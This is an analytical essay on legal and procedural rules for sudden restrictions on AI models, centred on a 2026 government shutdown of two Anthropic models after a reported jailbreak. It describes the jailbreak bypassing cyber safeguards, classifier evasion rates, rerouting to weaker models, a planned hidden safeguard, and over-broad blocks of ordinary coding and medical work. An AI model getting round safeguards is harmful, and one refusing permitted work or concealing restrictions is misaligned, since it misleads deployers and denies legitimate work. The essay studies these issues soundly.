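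The regulation also requires a platform that restricts or suspends a particular business to explain the specific facts behind its decision by the time the decision takes effect. The business can dispute those facts through an internal complaints process, and if the platform reverses its decision, it must reinstate the business without undue delay. A platform that ends its service to a business must normally give its reasons 30 days ahead.

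A platform can skip the 15 days' notice if the law requires an immediate change, or if it needs to defend itself, its consumers or its business users against an "unforeseen and imminent danger" from fraud, malware, spam, data breaches or other cybersecurity risks. For AI models, this exception would probably cover a jailbreak that helps people break into customers' accounts. It would fit badly if the jailbreak helped someone design a biological virus, which isn't a cybersecurity risk and mostly endangers people who have never used the service. Lawmakers wrote the exception with marketplaces in mind, so anyone who copied it into a rule for AI developers would need to widen it.

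The regulation almost certainly doesn't cover the hospital firm's access to a model. It applies to services that let businesses offer goods or services to consumers, with the aim of starting direct transactions between them. The developer sells the firm a component of its product and doesn't introduce it to customers. The firm's customers are also hospitals, and the regulation counts only private individuals as consumers. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, finds a similar gap for AI shopping agents, which can buy from a shop's website for a consumer without the agent's provider making a contract with the shop.

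The regulation is more likely to cover parts of an AI product that work like an app store. A company that sells to European consumers through an app listed inside a chatbot may therefore be entitled to an explanation when the developer removes it. If the regulation covered a GPT that sold a company's services to European consumers, OpenAI's right to remove the GPT for any reason would be open to challenge, because platforms must state their grounds for removal in advance. Even then, the 15-day notice period applies only to changes in the terms and specifications that govern the contract. A developer might still be able to make a classifier stricter without notice if the written terms stayed the same, as appears to be the case with the 30-day period in Anthropic's standard contract.

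This protection may soon disappear, because the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in November 2025 as part of a package of changes to digital law. The Commission called the regulation outdated and superseded by newer rules. Göhsl explains that the Commission sees little practical use for it alongside the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, though the Digital Markets Act uses definitions from it and would need amending.

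The EU's governments have moved faster than its Parliament. Governments had reached substantial agreement on this part of the package by June 2026 (Council of the EU, *Guidance for further work*, 2026). That same month, Parliament's legal affairs committee recommended keeping the regulation (Tar, *EU lawmakers seek to preserve data rules, oppose repeal of business regulation*, 2026). The governments settled their negotiating position on the whole package on October 21. Four days later, Parliament still had no position, so negotiations couldn't begin (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). EU leaders had asked for a deal by the end of the year, which now looks unlikely.

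### Information without notice under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives deployers a right to information about a general-purpose model but no notice period. The developer must give companies that build on the model up-to-date documentation of its capabilities and limits. Klyman notes that this documentation must include the usage policy. The hospital firm could learn from it that the developer has banned toxicology questions, but the Act doesn't require the developer to tell the firm before the ban starts.

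The Act also doesn't require developers to enforce their usage policies. According to Klyman, China's 2023 rules for generative AI do require providers to act against illegal uses, for example by warning users, limiting functions or suspending service.

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When a deployer requests information it needs to understand the model or meet its own legal duties, signatories promise to answer, normally within 14 days. That is too slow to help the firm on a Monday morning, but it could help the firm plan a permanent repair. If a developer ignores its duties under the Act, the firm can complain to the Commission's AI Office.

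Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, to the AI Office. Under the code, the first report is due within two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within ten if somebody has died. Deployers have no right to see these reports. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so the hospital firm could face a sudden restriction that the developer didn't choose.

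Under the Act, a company that provides a high-risk system and has reason to think it breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the organisations using it. The hospital firm's product could well count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment. The firm would then be the provider, so it would have to warn hospitals about a fault. The same rule doesn't require the developer of the underlying model to warn the firm.

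The Act also requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing with each system's provider on what information and technical help they will give. The hospital firm could ask for a promise of warnings in that agreement, though a small customer might struggle to get one.

The high-risk rules will not apply for some time. Amendments to the Act entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. The European Outdoor Group's *Projects & Resources* reports that Parliament's negotiators and the Council both wanted to delay the main duties to December 2027 for systems in sensitive fields such as employment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The final deal also set a fixed timetable, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

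### Explaining safety changes in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires AI developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

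This duty resembles an interim final rule in that the developer can act first and explain afterwards. But it covers the developer's framework, which describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A developer would have to justify dropping a promised safety test, but it usually wouldn't have to justify suddenly blocking all medical questions unless it had also rewritten its framework.

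SB 53 gives deployers some information about new models by requiring developers to publish, by the time of release, each model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The same requirement applies to substantially modified versions, but a new classifier around an unchanged model might not count as a substantial modification.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports could lead the state to act against a danger, but the law doesn't require developers to send the hospital firm a copy.

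The provision most relevant to pretext bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models. A developer that invented a pathogen scare to cut off a competitor could face a penalty of up to $1 million. The ban doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so an honest overestimate shouldn't be penalized. The ban also wouldn't cover an invented danger that was less than catastrophic, such as a wave of spam.

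New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators later amended it to follow California's law closely. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. As in California, the reports will go to the state.

### Deception and good faith

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. A developer that advertised a model's skill at reading lab results while secretly weakening those answers would run some risk of FTC action. A labelled refusal is much harder to call deceptive, even if it comes without warning.

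A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. In *Orkin Exterminating Co. v. FTC* (1988), the Eleventh Circuit upheld the FTC's finding against a pest control company that had raised the yearly fee for about 207,000 customers after promising never to raise it. Orkin made money by breaking a clear promise, and its customers got nothing in return. A developer that blocks help with viruses can point to a large public benefit, and it has probably never promised to keep answering. The FTC has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers, so the hospital firm might qualify for protection, but it can't itself sue under the federal law.

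Contract law does let a deployer sue. American courts read into every contract a duty to carry it out in good faith, and in *K.M.C. Co. v. Irving Trust* (1985), the Sixth Circuit decided that this duty included notice. K.M.C., a Tennessee grocery company, had a $3.5 million credit line with the bank Irving Trust. In 1982, the bank refused an $800,000 advance without warning, and the company collapsed. The court upheld a $7.5 million jury award because the bank should have given K.M.C. time to look for money elsewhere, unless it had a valid business reason not to.

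That exception works much like good cause, and a developer facing a dangerous jailbreak would have an excellent reason for giving no notice. The hospital firm would have a better case if the developer had known about the problem for four months, as in the earlier insurance premium example.

Other courts have been less generous. In *Kham & Nate's Shoes No. 2 v. First Bank of Whiting* (1990), the Seventh Circuit held that a bank could stop lending to a struggling shoe retailer because their contract allowed it to, reasoning that good faith couldn't override a right the contract plainly gave. Under Anthropic's standard terms, a court that followed this approach would probably rule against the hospital firm. The firm would have a better chance if it could show that the developer never believed in the danger, because a contractual right to suspend service over a risk doesn't obviously cover a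 risk the developer made up.

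## Sudden AI restrictions of 2025 and 2026

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and within hours nobody could use either model.

The episode involved several restrictions that need to be judged separately. The government issued a directive, Anthropic complied by cutting off all its customers, and it then added a stricter classifier before Fable 5 became available again. The same questions apply to each restriction and to the other cases of 2025 and 2026: what someone had found, what evidence they showed, how much notice they gave, how narrow and visible the restriction was, who could object, and when it ended.

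| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs an executive order on testing powerful AI models before release |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small vetted group |
| June 12 | Lutnick's letter arrives, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| June 23 | A company that builds on Fable 5 sues the government |
| June 26 | The Commerce Department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
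| June 30 | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide with the stricter classifier |

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) should have made such an episode less likely. The executive order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The framework would let a developer give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to qualify. Trump specified that this part of the order did not authorise mandatory licensing. But the order did not limit the government's powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence under export control law.

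### Two accounts of the same Friday

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* summarises the fullest version of the government's account, given by David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the cyber capabilities of Mythos 5. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he refused. He said the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was clearly serious. He also denied that the controls were connected to Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government.

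Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a similar account from officials. They said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities, and that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic beforehand that this release would be the first test of the new executive order.

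Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, described a much smaller problem. The company said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials' first call also lacked details and consisted of a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source said that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything.

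Both sides agree that somebody got past a safeguard, that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, and that Anthropic didn't do so voluntarily. Outsiders can't settle whether Anthropic also refused to repair the model, because the evidence comes from the participants and anonymous sources on each side. They can better judge how dangerous the jailbreak was.

Anthropic later tested other companies' models as well as its own and found that weaker models could do the same things. It listed eight that could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack, including two from OpenAI, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model it tested. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but people outside the company reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, who heads the firm Luta Security and had seen a copy of Amazon's findings, said they involved prompts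 meant to support defensive security work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous.

The government has not published any tests. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reports that he referred questions about the analysis to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI researchers later tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the ban was based on CAISI's work, it is hard to explain why CAISI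 viewed the original safeguards so favourably, unless it hadn't finished testing them by June 12.

The news site Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would help explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use and which had fewer safeguards to bypass. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspected access was an important reason, the two weeks Anthropic spent fixing the jailbreak didn't address it.

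Based on the public evidence, Anthropic's description of the jailbreak is the more convincing one. Classified evidence could change that, but the government hasn't shown any to the deployers who lost access to the model.

### A letter instead of a rule

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect at once, without notice and comment, and that the department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The government therefore didn't have to claim good cause, publish anything or ask for comments afterwards.

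Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, and Newstimes published its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick required a licence "until further notice" before any foreign person anywhere could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited his legal powers but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied these powers to foreigners of every nationality, including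 Anthropic's foreign employees. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he didn't identify any military intelligence use that the models made possible.

The second power depends on a judgement about risk but doesn't clearly require the department to explain that judgement to the company. The first may require more of the department. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law sets out for emerging technologies. Their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) also asked for the technical evaluations, the criteria for restoring access and the name of whoever would decide. Kessler later testified that no interagency review had taken place and that letters like the department's didn't require one.

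It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside its control. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. The government's best reply may be that people can train a rival model on the answers of an advanced one, so access gradually gives away the technology. The Harvard essay finds this unpersuasive, because export rules don't treat showing someone a compiled program as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face.

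### What deployers lost

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case management tools for lawyers, sued the US government on June 23. Its software team includes Canadians who work from Canada, so the directive would have hurt the company even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans. In its complaint, the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the court to vacate the directive, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, which made the request largely moot.

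Companies tend to describe their losses in strong terms when they want an emergency order. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, so a careful deployer would probably still have been testing it. The hospital firm, which needs three months to test a new model, would still have been using an older one, and Anthropic left all its other models running. If the same letter had arrived a year after release, the firm could have been running its whole product on Fable 5. The June shutdown is therefore a poor guide to the losses a sudden withdrawal usually causes.

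The deployers most exposed were those whose software moves to the newest model automatically. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, singles out this group. The firm also told companies to check for indirect connections, such as another supplier's sales tool that sends requests to Fable 5 in the background. Claude Opus 4.8 was available as a replacement, but the firm warned that customer commitments, data rules or a duty to validate the software might require a review before anyone switched. A deployer could therefore wait weeks for approval to use a technical change that took minutes to make.

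Deployers also didn't know how long the shutdown would last. It made sense to wait if service would resume on Monday, but not if rebuilding a product on another model would spare customers a six-month outage. The phrase "until further notice" gave deployers no basis for choosing. Even on June 30, Anthropic could give a return date only for its own services. Customers who bought access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft learned only that it would return as soon as possible.

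Some of the people who lost access had been working on the models' safety. The UK's AI Security Institute had to stop partway through its evaluation. Rozenshtein noted that export controls on a model could also shut out foreign researchers at Anthropic whom the company might need to fix the problem. American infrastructure operators went without Mythos 5 for two weeks, and Anthropic's partners abroad waited longer.

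### Judging the directive

Officials had some good reasons to move fast. A company with the expertise to recognise a serious jailbreak had warned them about one in a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. If the jailbreak had unlocked all of Mythos 5's capabilities, a month of consultation would have been far too long. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that officials acted about a day after the warning. Nobody can therefore accuse them of delaying in an emergency, as judges have accused some agencies of doing.

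But they could have checked within a few days whether weaker models find the same flaws, using only the Amazon report and access to a few other models. If weaker models do find them, withdrawing Fable 5 prevents almost no harm, and r in the developer's comparison is close to zero. Anthropic had also required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. The model was three days old on June 12, so the company should still have had the data to check whether anyone else had used the technique.

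Officials who didn't want to leave the model running during the tests could have ordered a short suspension. Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review, followed if necessary by a temporary order and a written decision within 30 days. Orders would lapse if the government missed its deadlines. If deployers lost the same amount each day, a 72-hour suspension would have cost them a sixth of what the 18 days did. Under his proposal, a narrow jailbreak would lead to a repair and closer monitoring, and only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order. Rasser wants a new agency to run this process, which would take an act of Congress, but Lutnick could have put an end date in his letter without new legislation.

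The directive was also poorly targeted. The reported danger was that people could use Fable 5 to find and exploit software flaws, which American criminals can do as well as foreign ones. Requiring Anthropic to block all security work on Fable 5 until it repaired the classifier would have addressed that danger more directly, without affecting uses such as analyzing contracts or interpreting blood results. The ban on foreigners makes more sense if the government was worried about Chinese access. Even then, a ban limited to a few countries would have been much narrower than one that included Canadians, though the government might answer that spies can use an account in Canada.

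Unequal treatment can also be a sign that a stated reason is an excuse. The government put no such controls on GPT-5.5, though Anthropic said that model could find the same flaws. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive as vindication of the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic. But two weeks later the administration also asked OpenAI to limit a new model, which suggests officials were worried about more than Anthropic. The evidence doesn't settle their motive.

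Anthropic could object to the directive in meetings with officials, which a source told Fox Business were held online daily. Deployers had no part in those meetings and could challenge the directive only by suing.

The government loosened the directive in steps. On June 26, Lutnick let listed organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The list included more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Four days later, he withdrew the controls completely. He had imposed them in a private letter but announced their withdrawal in a public post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export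 restrictions*.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if the company didn't keep to this or if circumstances changed. The promise about future models goes well beyond fixing one security flaw. An official had told Fox Business that the episode had damaged trust in the company, and a government that distrusts a developer might reasonably want such promises. But the government obtained them while Anthropic's best products were off the market, and other developers will have noticed. The path in the executive order no longer seems entirely voluntary, since Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit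 the spread of their models if they don't follow it.

The order Lutnick signed applied worldwide, had no end date, and contained no reasons. It was not defensible on what officials knew that Friday, though an emergency order lasting a few days, with a sentence or two about the danger, would have been.

### Judging the total withdrawal

Anthropic cut off Americans too because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. The order took effect immediately and carried criminal penalties, so the company could hardly keep serving users while it worked out their nationalities.

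Its customers couldn't have done the checking that night either. If the hospital firm had already moved to Fable 5, it would have had to ask every hospital to certify every user. The firm probably doesn't know the doctors' immigration status, and a doctor in Ohio on a temporary visa would have counted as a foreign national.

The case for a total withdrawal weakened as the days passed. After about a week, some customers, particularly small firms that don't sell to the public, could have proved that only Americans used their systems. Anthropic might have offered them a separate service. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic considered this, and it may have judged that building a nationality check would take as long as getting the order lifted. A mistake in checking nationality could also have led to prosecution and damaged the negotiations. These are decent reasons, but hearing them would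 have helped deployers.

Anthropic handled the announcement well for a company with a few hours to act. It said the same evening which models it was disabling and that the others would keep working. It explained why Americans were losing access and how it understood the government's concern. Nobody had to wonder whether a bad answer came from a weakened model. Anthropic also used the statement to argue its side of the dispute, and deployers had to read it with that in mind, but it gave them more information than the government did.

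It is harder to judge whether Anthropic could have prevented all this. If its source is right about the first call, officials wanted a product used by hundreds of millions of people taken down in an hour and a half and wouldn't say why. A company that always agreed to such requests would be very unpredictable to build on. But instead of withdrawing the model or refusing, Anthropic could have offered to block every cybersecurity request on Fable 5 that afternoon while it examined the report. Security companies would have lost a useful tool for a few days, but nearly everyone else would have kept the model. There is no way to know whether officials would have accepted.

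### Judging the new classifier

The classifier added when Fable 5 returned is the narrowest of the June restrictions. Anthropic trained it to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company says the reported technique still gets through in fewer than 1% of cases, and that the answers in those cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic also warned users to expect more false positives in routine coding and debugging.

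When Anthropic blocks a request, it tells the user and then sends the request to Opus 4.8. It had reason to be careful to disclose this, because three weeks earlier it had apologised for planning to hide another safeguard. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had also faced a wave of complaints earlier in the year, after it quietly changed its coding tool in ways that developers said made it worse.

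Anthropic announced the new classifier on June 30, giving customers one day's notice before Fable 5 returned on July 1. A longer wait would have been worse for deployers, who preferred a stricter Fable 5 to none. Anthropic worked on the classifier with the government and reviewed the report with partners including Amazon. But during the two weeks it spent on the problem, it could have let a few software companies try the classifier on ordinary debugging work without revealing the technique. That might have removed some of the false positives before launch.

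The classifier's benefit is less clear. According to Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration as Fable 5, so when the classifier blocks someone using the reported technique, it passes the request to a model that can do the same work. If the tests are right, the classifier prevents very little harm, though honest programmers also lose little because they get a nearly equivalent answer on these tasks. It may still be useful if somebody could have extended the technique to more dangerous requests, which a test of the original report wouldn't detect.

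A simpler explanation is that Anthropic needed a fix it could show the government. That isn't a bad reason to add a classifier when the alternative is no model at all. But it means Anthropic accepted the false positives partly to end the directive, and deployers should want it to review them now that the pressure is gone.

### Restricting a model before anyone depends on it

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the Trump administration would get its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a restriction the government had requested. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (Matt O'Brien, Associated Press, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

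OpenAI and Google set limits on other new models in the autumn. On September 1, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but give only selected testers its strongest cybersecurity abilities, according to Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. On September 30, Google announced that only vetted cybersecurity experts would get Gemini 4 Argon for now, according to eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

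None of these decisions broke a product, because nobody had built one on the model yet. In the developer's comparison, L is close to zero before release, so a developer needs much less evidence to justify caution. Still, a security company left off the approved list may have to compete for months against a company that has the better model, and it may not know who chose the list or how to get on it. A thirty-day notice period wouldn't address that complaint about fairness.

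Anthropic had taken a similar step a year earlier, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for the first time. The company could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could give serious help to someone making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it hadn't established that it could. It therefore added classifiers for a narrow range of weapons questions and strengthened its protection against model theft.

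Anthropic acknowledged that it was acting under uncertainty and called the measure precautionary and provisional. Because the restrictions arrived with the model, deployers could test both together, and few had reason to ask about nerve agents. Anthropic released later models under the same standard, so the measure was less temporary than "provisional" implied. Those models were more capable, which was a good reason to keep the safeguards. Still, deployers can't assume that a restriction will end because a developer calls it provisional.

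### GPT-5.3-Codex and the wrong programmers

When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, again as a precaution and without definitive evidence that it was. When its automated systems suspected that a request involved a cyberattack, OpenAI sent the request to the less capable GPT-5.2. Security professionals could apply for trusted access to avoid this rerouting.

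Programmers soon complained that the system was catching ordinary work. Such mistakes are difficult to avoid because attackers and maintainers both look for faults in code. The complaints came after release, so the people who knew what normal programming looked like were correcting the system while it was already affecting them.

Rerouting is gentler than a refusal because the user still gets an answer. But if users aren't told about the switch, false positives go unreported, as they would have with Anthropic's hidden safeguard. Engineers comparing GPT-5.3-Codex with a competitor could also evaluate GPT-5.2 by mistake. Clearly labeling every rerouted answer would prevent both problems while barely weakening security, since an attacker would learn only that something had triggered a classifier.

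Trusted access is a good remedy for a security company that expects to trigger the restrictions every day. Someone who maintains an accounting program and has a single request rerouted by mistake would find it less useful and needs a quick way to report the error.

### When the delay is the problem

In early January 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. On January 9, xAI limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. Less than a week later, it said it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing.

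Grok was posting the images on X, so the evidence of harm was public. A month's notice would only have let users make more of them. Of all the restrictions in these two years, this one had the strongest case for coming without warning. The main criticism is that it came late, because people had been complaining since around the turn of the year.

The first restriction also had the wrong scope, because it reduced the number of people who could make the images but still let paying users make the harmful edits. British officials objected that it turned an abusive feature into a premium service. It also stopped non-paying users from making harmless images. The second restriction targeted the harmful edits themselves, so it could protect more victims while blocking fewer harmless uses. A developer that isn't sure how to narrow an emergency restriction should usually consider what the model is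 doing before who is paying.

### Whether restrictions loosen again

Fable 5's biology block is the best test of this so far. At launch, Anthropic admitted that the model's safeguards were stricter than ideal and said it aimed to reduce false positives later, but it set no date. On August 7, 59 days after launch, it released the revision that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

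That compares well with the federal agencies, which had not followed more than half of their major interim rules with final ones. Anthropic also put the looser rules into effect the day it announced them, which it did not do with the relaxed parts of its 2025 usage policy. It also published an average improvement that deployers can compare with their own experience. If Fable 5 had been blocking 400 of every 1,000 requests from the hospital firm, an average improvement would reduce that to 60. The firm might do better than average, since Anthropic lists interpreting lab results among the uses that should improve most visibly.

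This is only one case, and Anthropic had strong reasons to follow through. Paying customers could see the block and were annoyed by it, and competitors were selling models that might answer the same questions. A restriction that affects fewer people, or that they can't see, would create less pressure. On June 30, Anthropic made a similar promise, with no deadline, to keep refining the cybersecurity classifier, but there it also has to satisfy the government.

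## A procedure for urgent changes to AI restrictions

A written procedure could have told deployers when Anthropic would next reconsider Fable 5's biology block, for which the company had set no date.

American federal agencies already have a model for handling urgent rule changes. In December 2024, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) adopted Recommendation 2024-6, on how agencies should involve the public when they skip the usual comment period. The recommendation isn't binding, but with modest changes, its list of what an interim rule should contain would suit an AI developer.

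| What ACUS recommends for an interim rule | Version for a developer | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Label it an "interim final rule" | Label it a temporary restriction, both in the notice and in each refusal | A deployer's software may receive a refusal before anyone reads the notice |
| Briefly explain why comment was impracticable or contrary to the public interest | Give a sentence or two at once and the evidence within seven days | Staff may still be running tests when they act |
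| State the rule's basis and purpose and the issues considered | Describe the affected requests, the milder measures staff considered and the rate of false positives in tests | Deployers can't read a classifier as they can read a rule |
| Take comments for at least 30 days, and in most cases at least 60, on the rule and on the decision to skip comment | Take comments for 30 days, with a faster route for mistaken blocks | Deployers can find mistakes within hours |
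| Describe any plans for further public engagement | Test revisions with deployers from several industries and name the companies consulted | Large customers could otherwise shape the classifier unnoticed |
| Give the effective date, and the expiry date if there is one | Always give an expiry date, normally 60 days away | A developer can easily forget a promise to revisit a restriction |
| Answer all significant comments and confirm, change or withdraw the rule | Do the same, answering similar complaints together | Thousands of deployers may report the same fault |

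Only the left-hand column comes from ACUS, which wrote for agencies and didn't discuss AI. The rest adapts that material to AI, and no developer appears to have tried the whole set.

The compulsory expiry date is the biggest departure from ACUS's 2024 recommendation, which asks agencies only to finish an interim rule "as expeditiously as possible", as far as their resources and priorities allow. In 1995, ACUS had gone further, suggesting that agencies consider an end date or a fixed period for acting on comments. Squillace, who wrote the background report for the 2024 recommendation, wanted interim rules to expire, normally within a year after comments close, because an agency that can keep using an interim rule has little incentive to finish it. He also describes a milder idea from the American Bar Association, under which an agency that missed its target date would explain why and set a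 new one, but the final recommendation includes neither proposal. More than half of agencies' major interim rules were never finalised, so a developer would do better to follow Squillace's proposal.

Sixty days is a judgement call, but it seems feasible given that Anthropic took 59 days to narrow Fable 5's biology block and about two weeks to train its new cybersecurity classifier. Agencies are slower even when hardly anyone objects. Squillace gives the example of bank regulators who issued an interim rule in March 2020, received six comments, most of them supportive, and published the final version at the end of September.

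### Three tracks

Most changes to a restriction aren't urgent, and only a few of the urgent ones need secrecy, so a developer could sort its changes into three tracks. The tracks and their deadlines are a proposal, and the developer should adjust them after using them in a few real emergencies.

| | Ordinary | Urgent | Confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Waiting would do little harm | Waiting would probably do more harm than acting without notice | The change is urgent, and explaining it would help people cause the harm |
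| Who decides | The team responsible for the rule | Any of several named staff, at any hour; a senior safety manager confirms within 48 hours | The same staff; an outside reviewer gets the full evidence within 7 days and gives a verdict within 14 more |
| What deployers are told | The draft, 30 days before it takes effect | The effect of the change, immediately; the reasons, within 7 days | The effect of the change, immediately; the reviewer's verdict, as soon as it is ready; the details, later |
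| Fallback model | Available for testing during the notice period | Named in the notice and kept unchanged while the restriction lasts | Named and unchanged, once staff have checked it for the same weakness |
| Vetted users | Can apply before the change | Keep access if approved in advance, unless the danger involves accounts like theirs | Keep access only if the reviewer agrees |
| Appeal | Comments on the draft | An answer on mistaken blocks within 2 working days, then a manager who didn't make the decision | An answer within 2 working days, then the outside reviewer |
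| End date | None needed | Day 60, unless the developer confirms or changes the restriction with reasons | Day 60 for the restriction and day 90 for the secrecy, unless the reviewer supports an extension |

The ordinary track should be the default. Changes that only loosen a restriction can take effect at once. Small corrections can follow ACUS's advice on direct final rules, so that one well-explained objection from a deployer would stop them. Such objections are probably uncommon. The law professor Lars Noah counted 915 direct final rules in the three years after ACUS's 1995 recommendation, and Squillace reports that agencies withdrew 59 of them, about 6%.

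On the urgent track, the developer does nearly all the paperwork after the restriction takes effect. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's production line, which any worker can stop by pulling a cord. An AI developer shouldn't give that power to every employee, because a false alarm could interrupt thousands of other companies. But several people on each shift should be able to impose a restriction without permission from the sales team. The manager who reviews the decision within 48 hours should ask whether a narrower restriction would work, since the person on shift may have used the broadest tool available.

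Developers need time to vet users for exemptions. Anthropic said in 2025 that it manually vetted the users it exempted from its weapons classifiers, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and had good information security. A developer can't do that for hundreds of applicants at short notice, so the hospital firm should apply before an emergency, and the developer should tell it which emergencies the exemption would cover.

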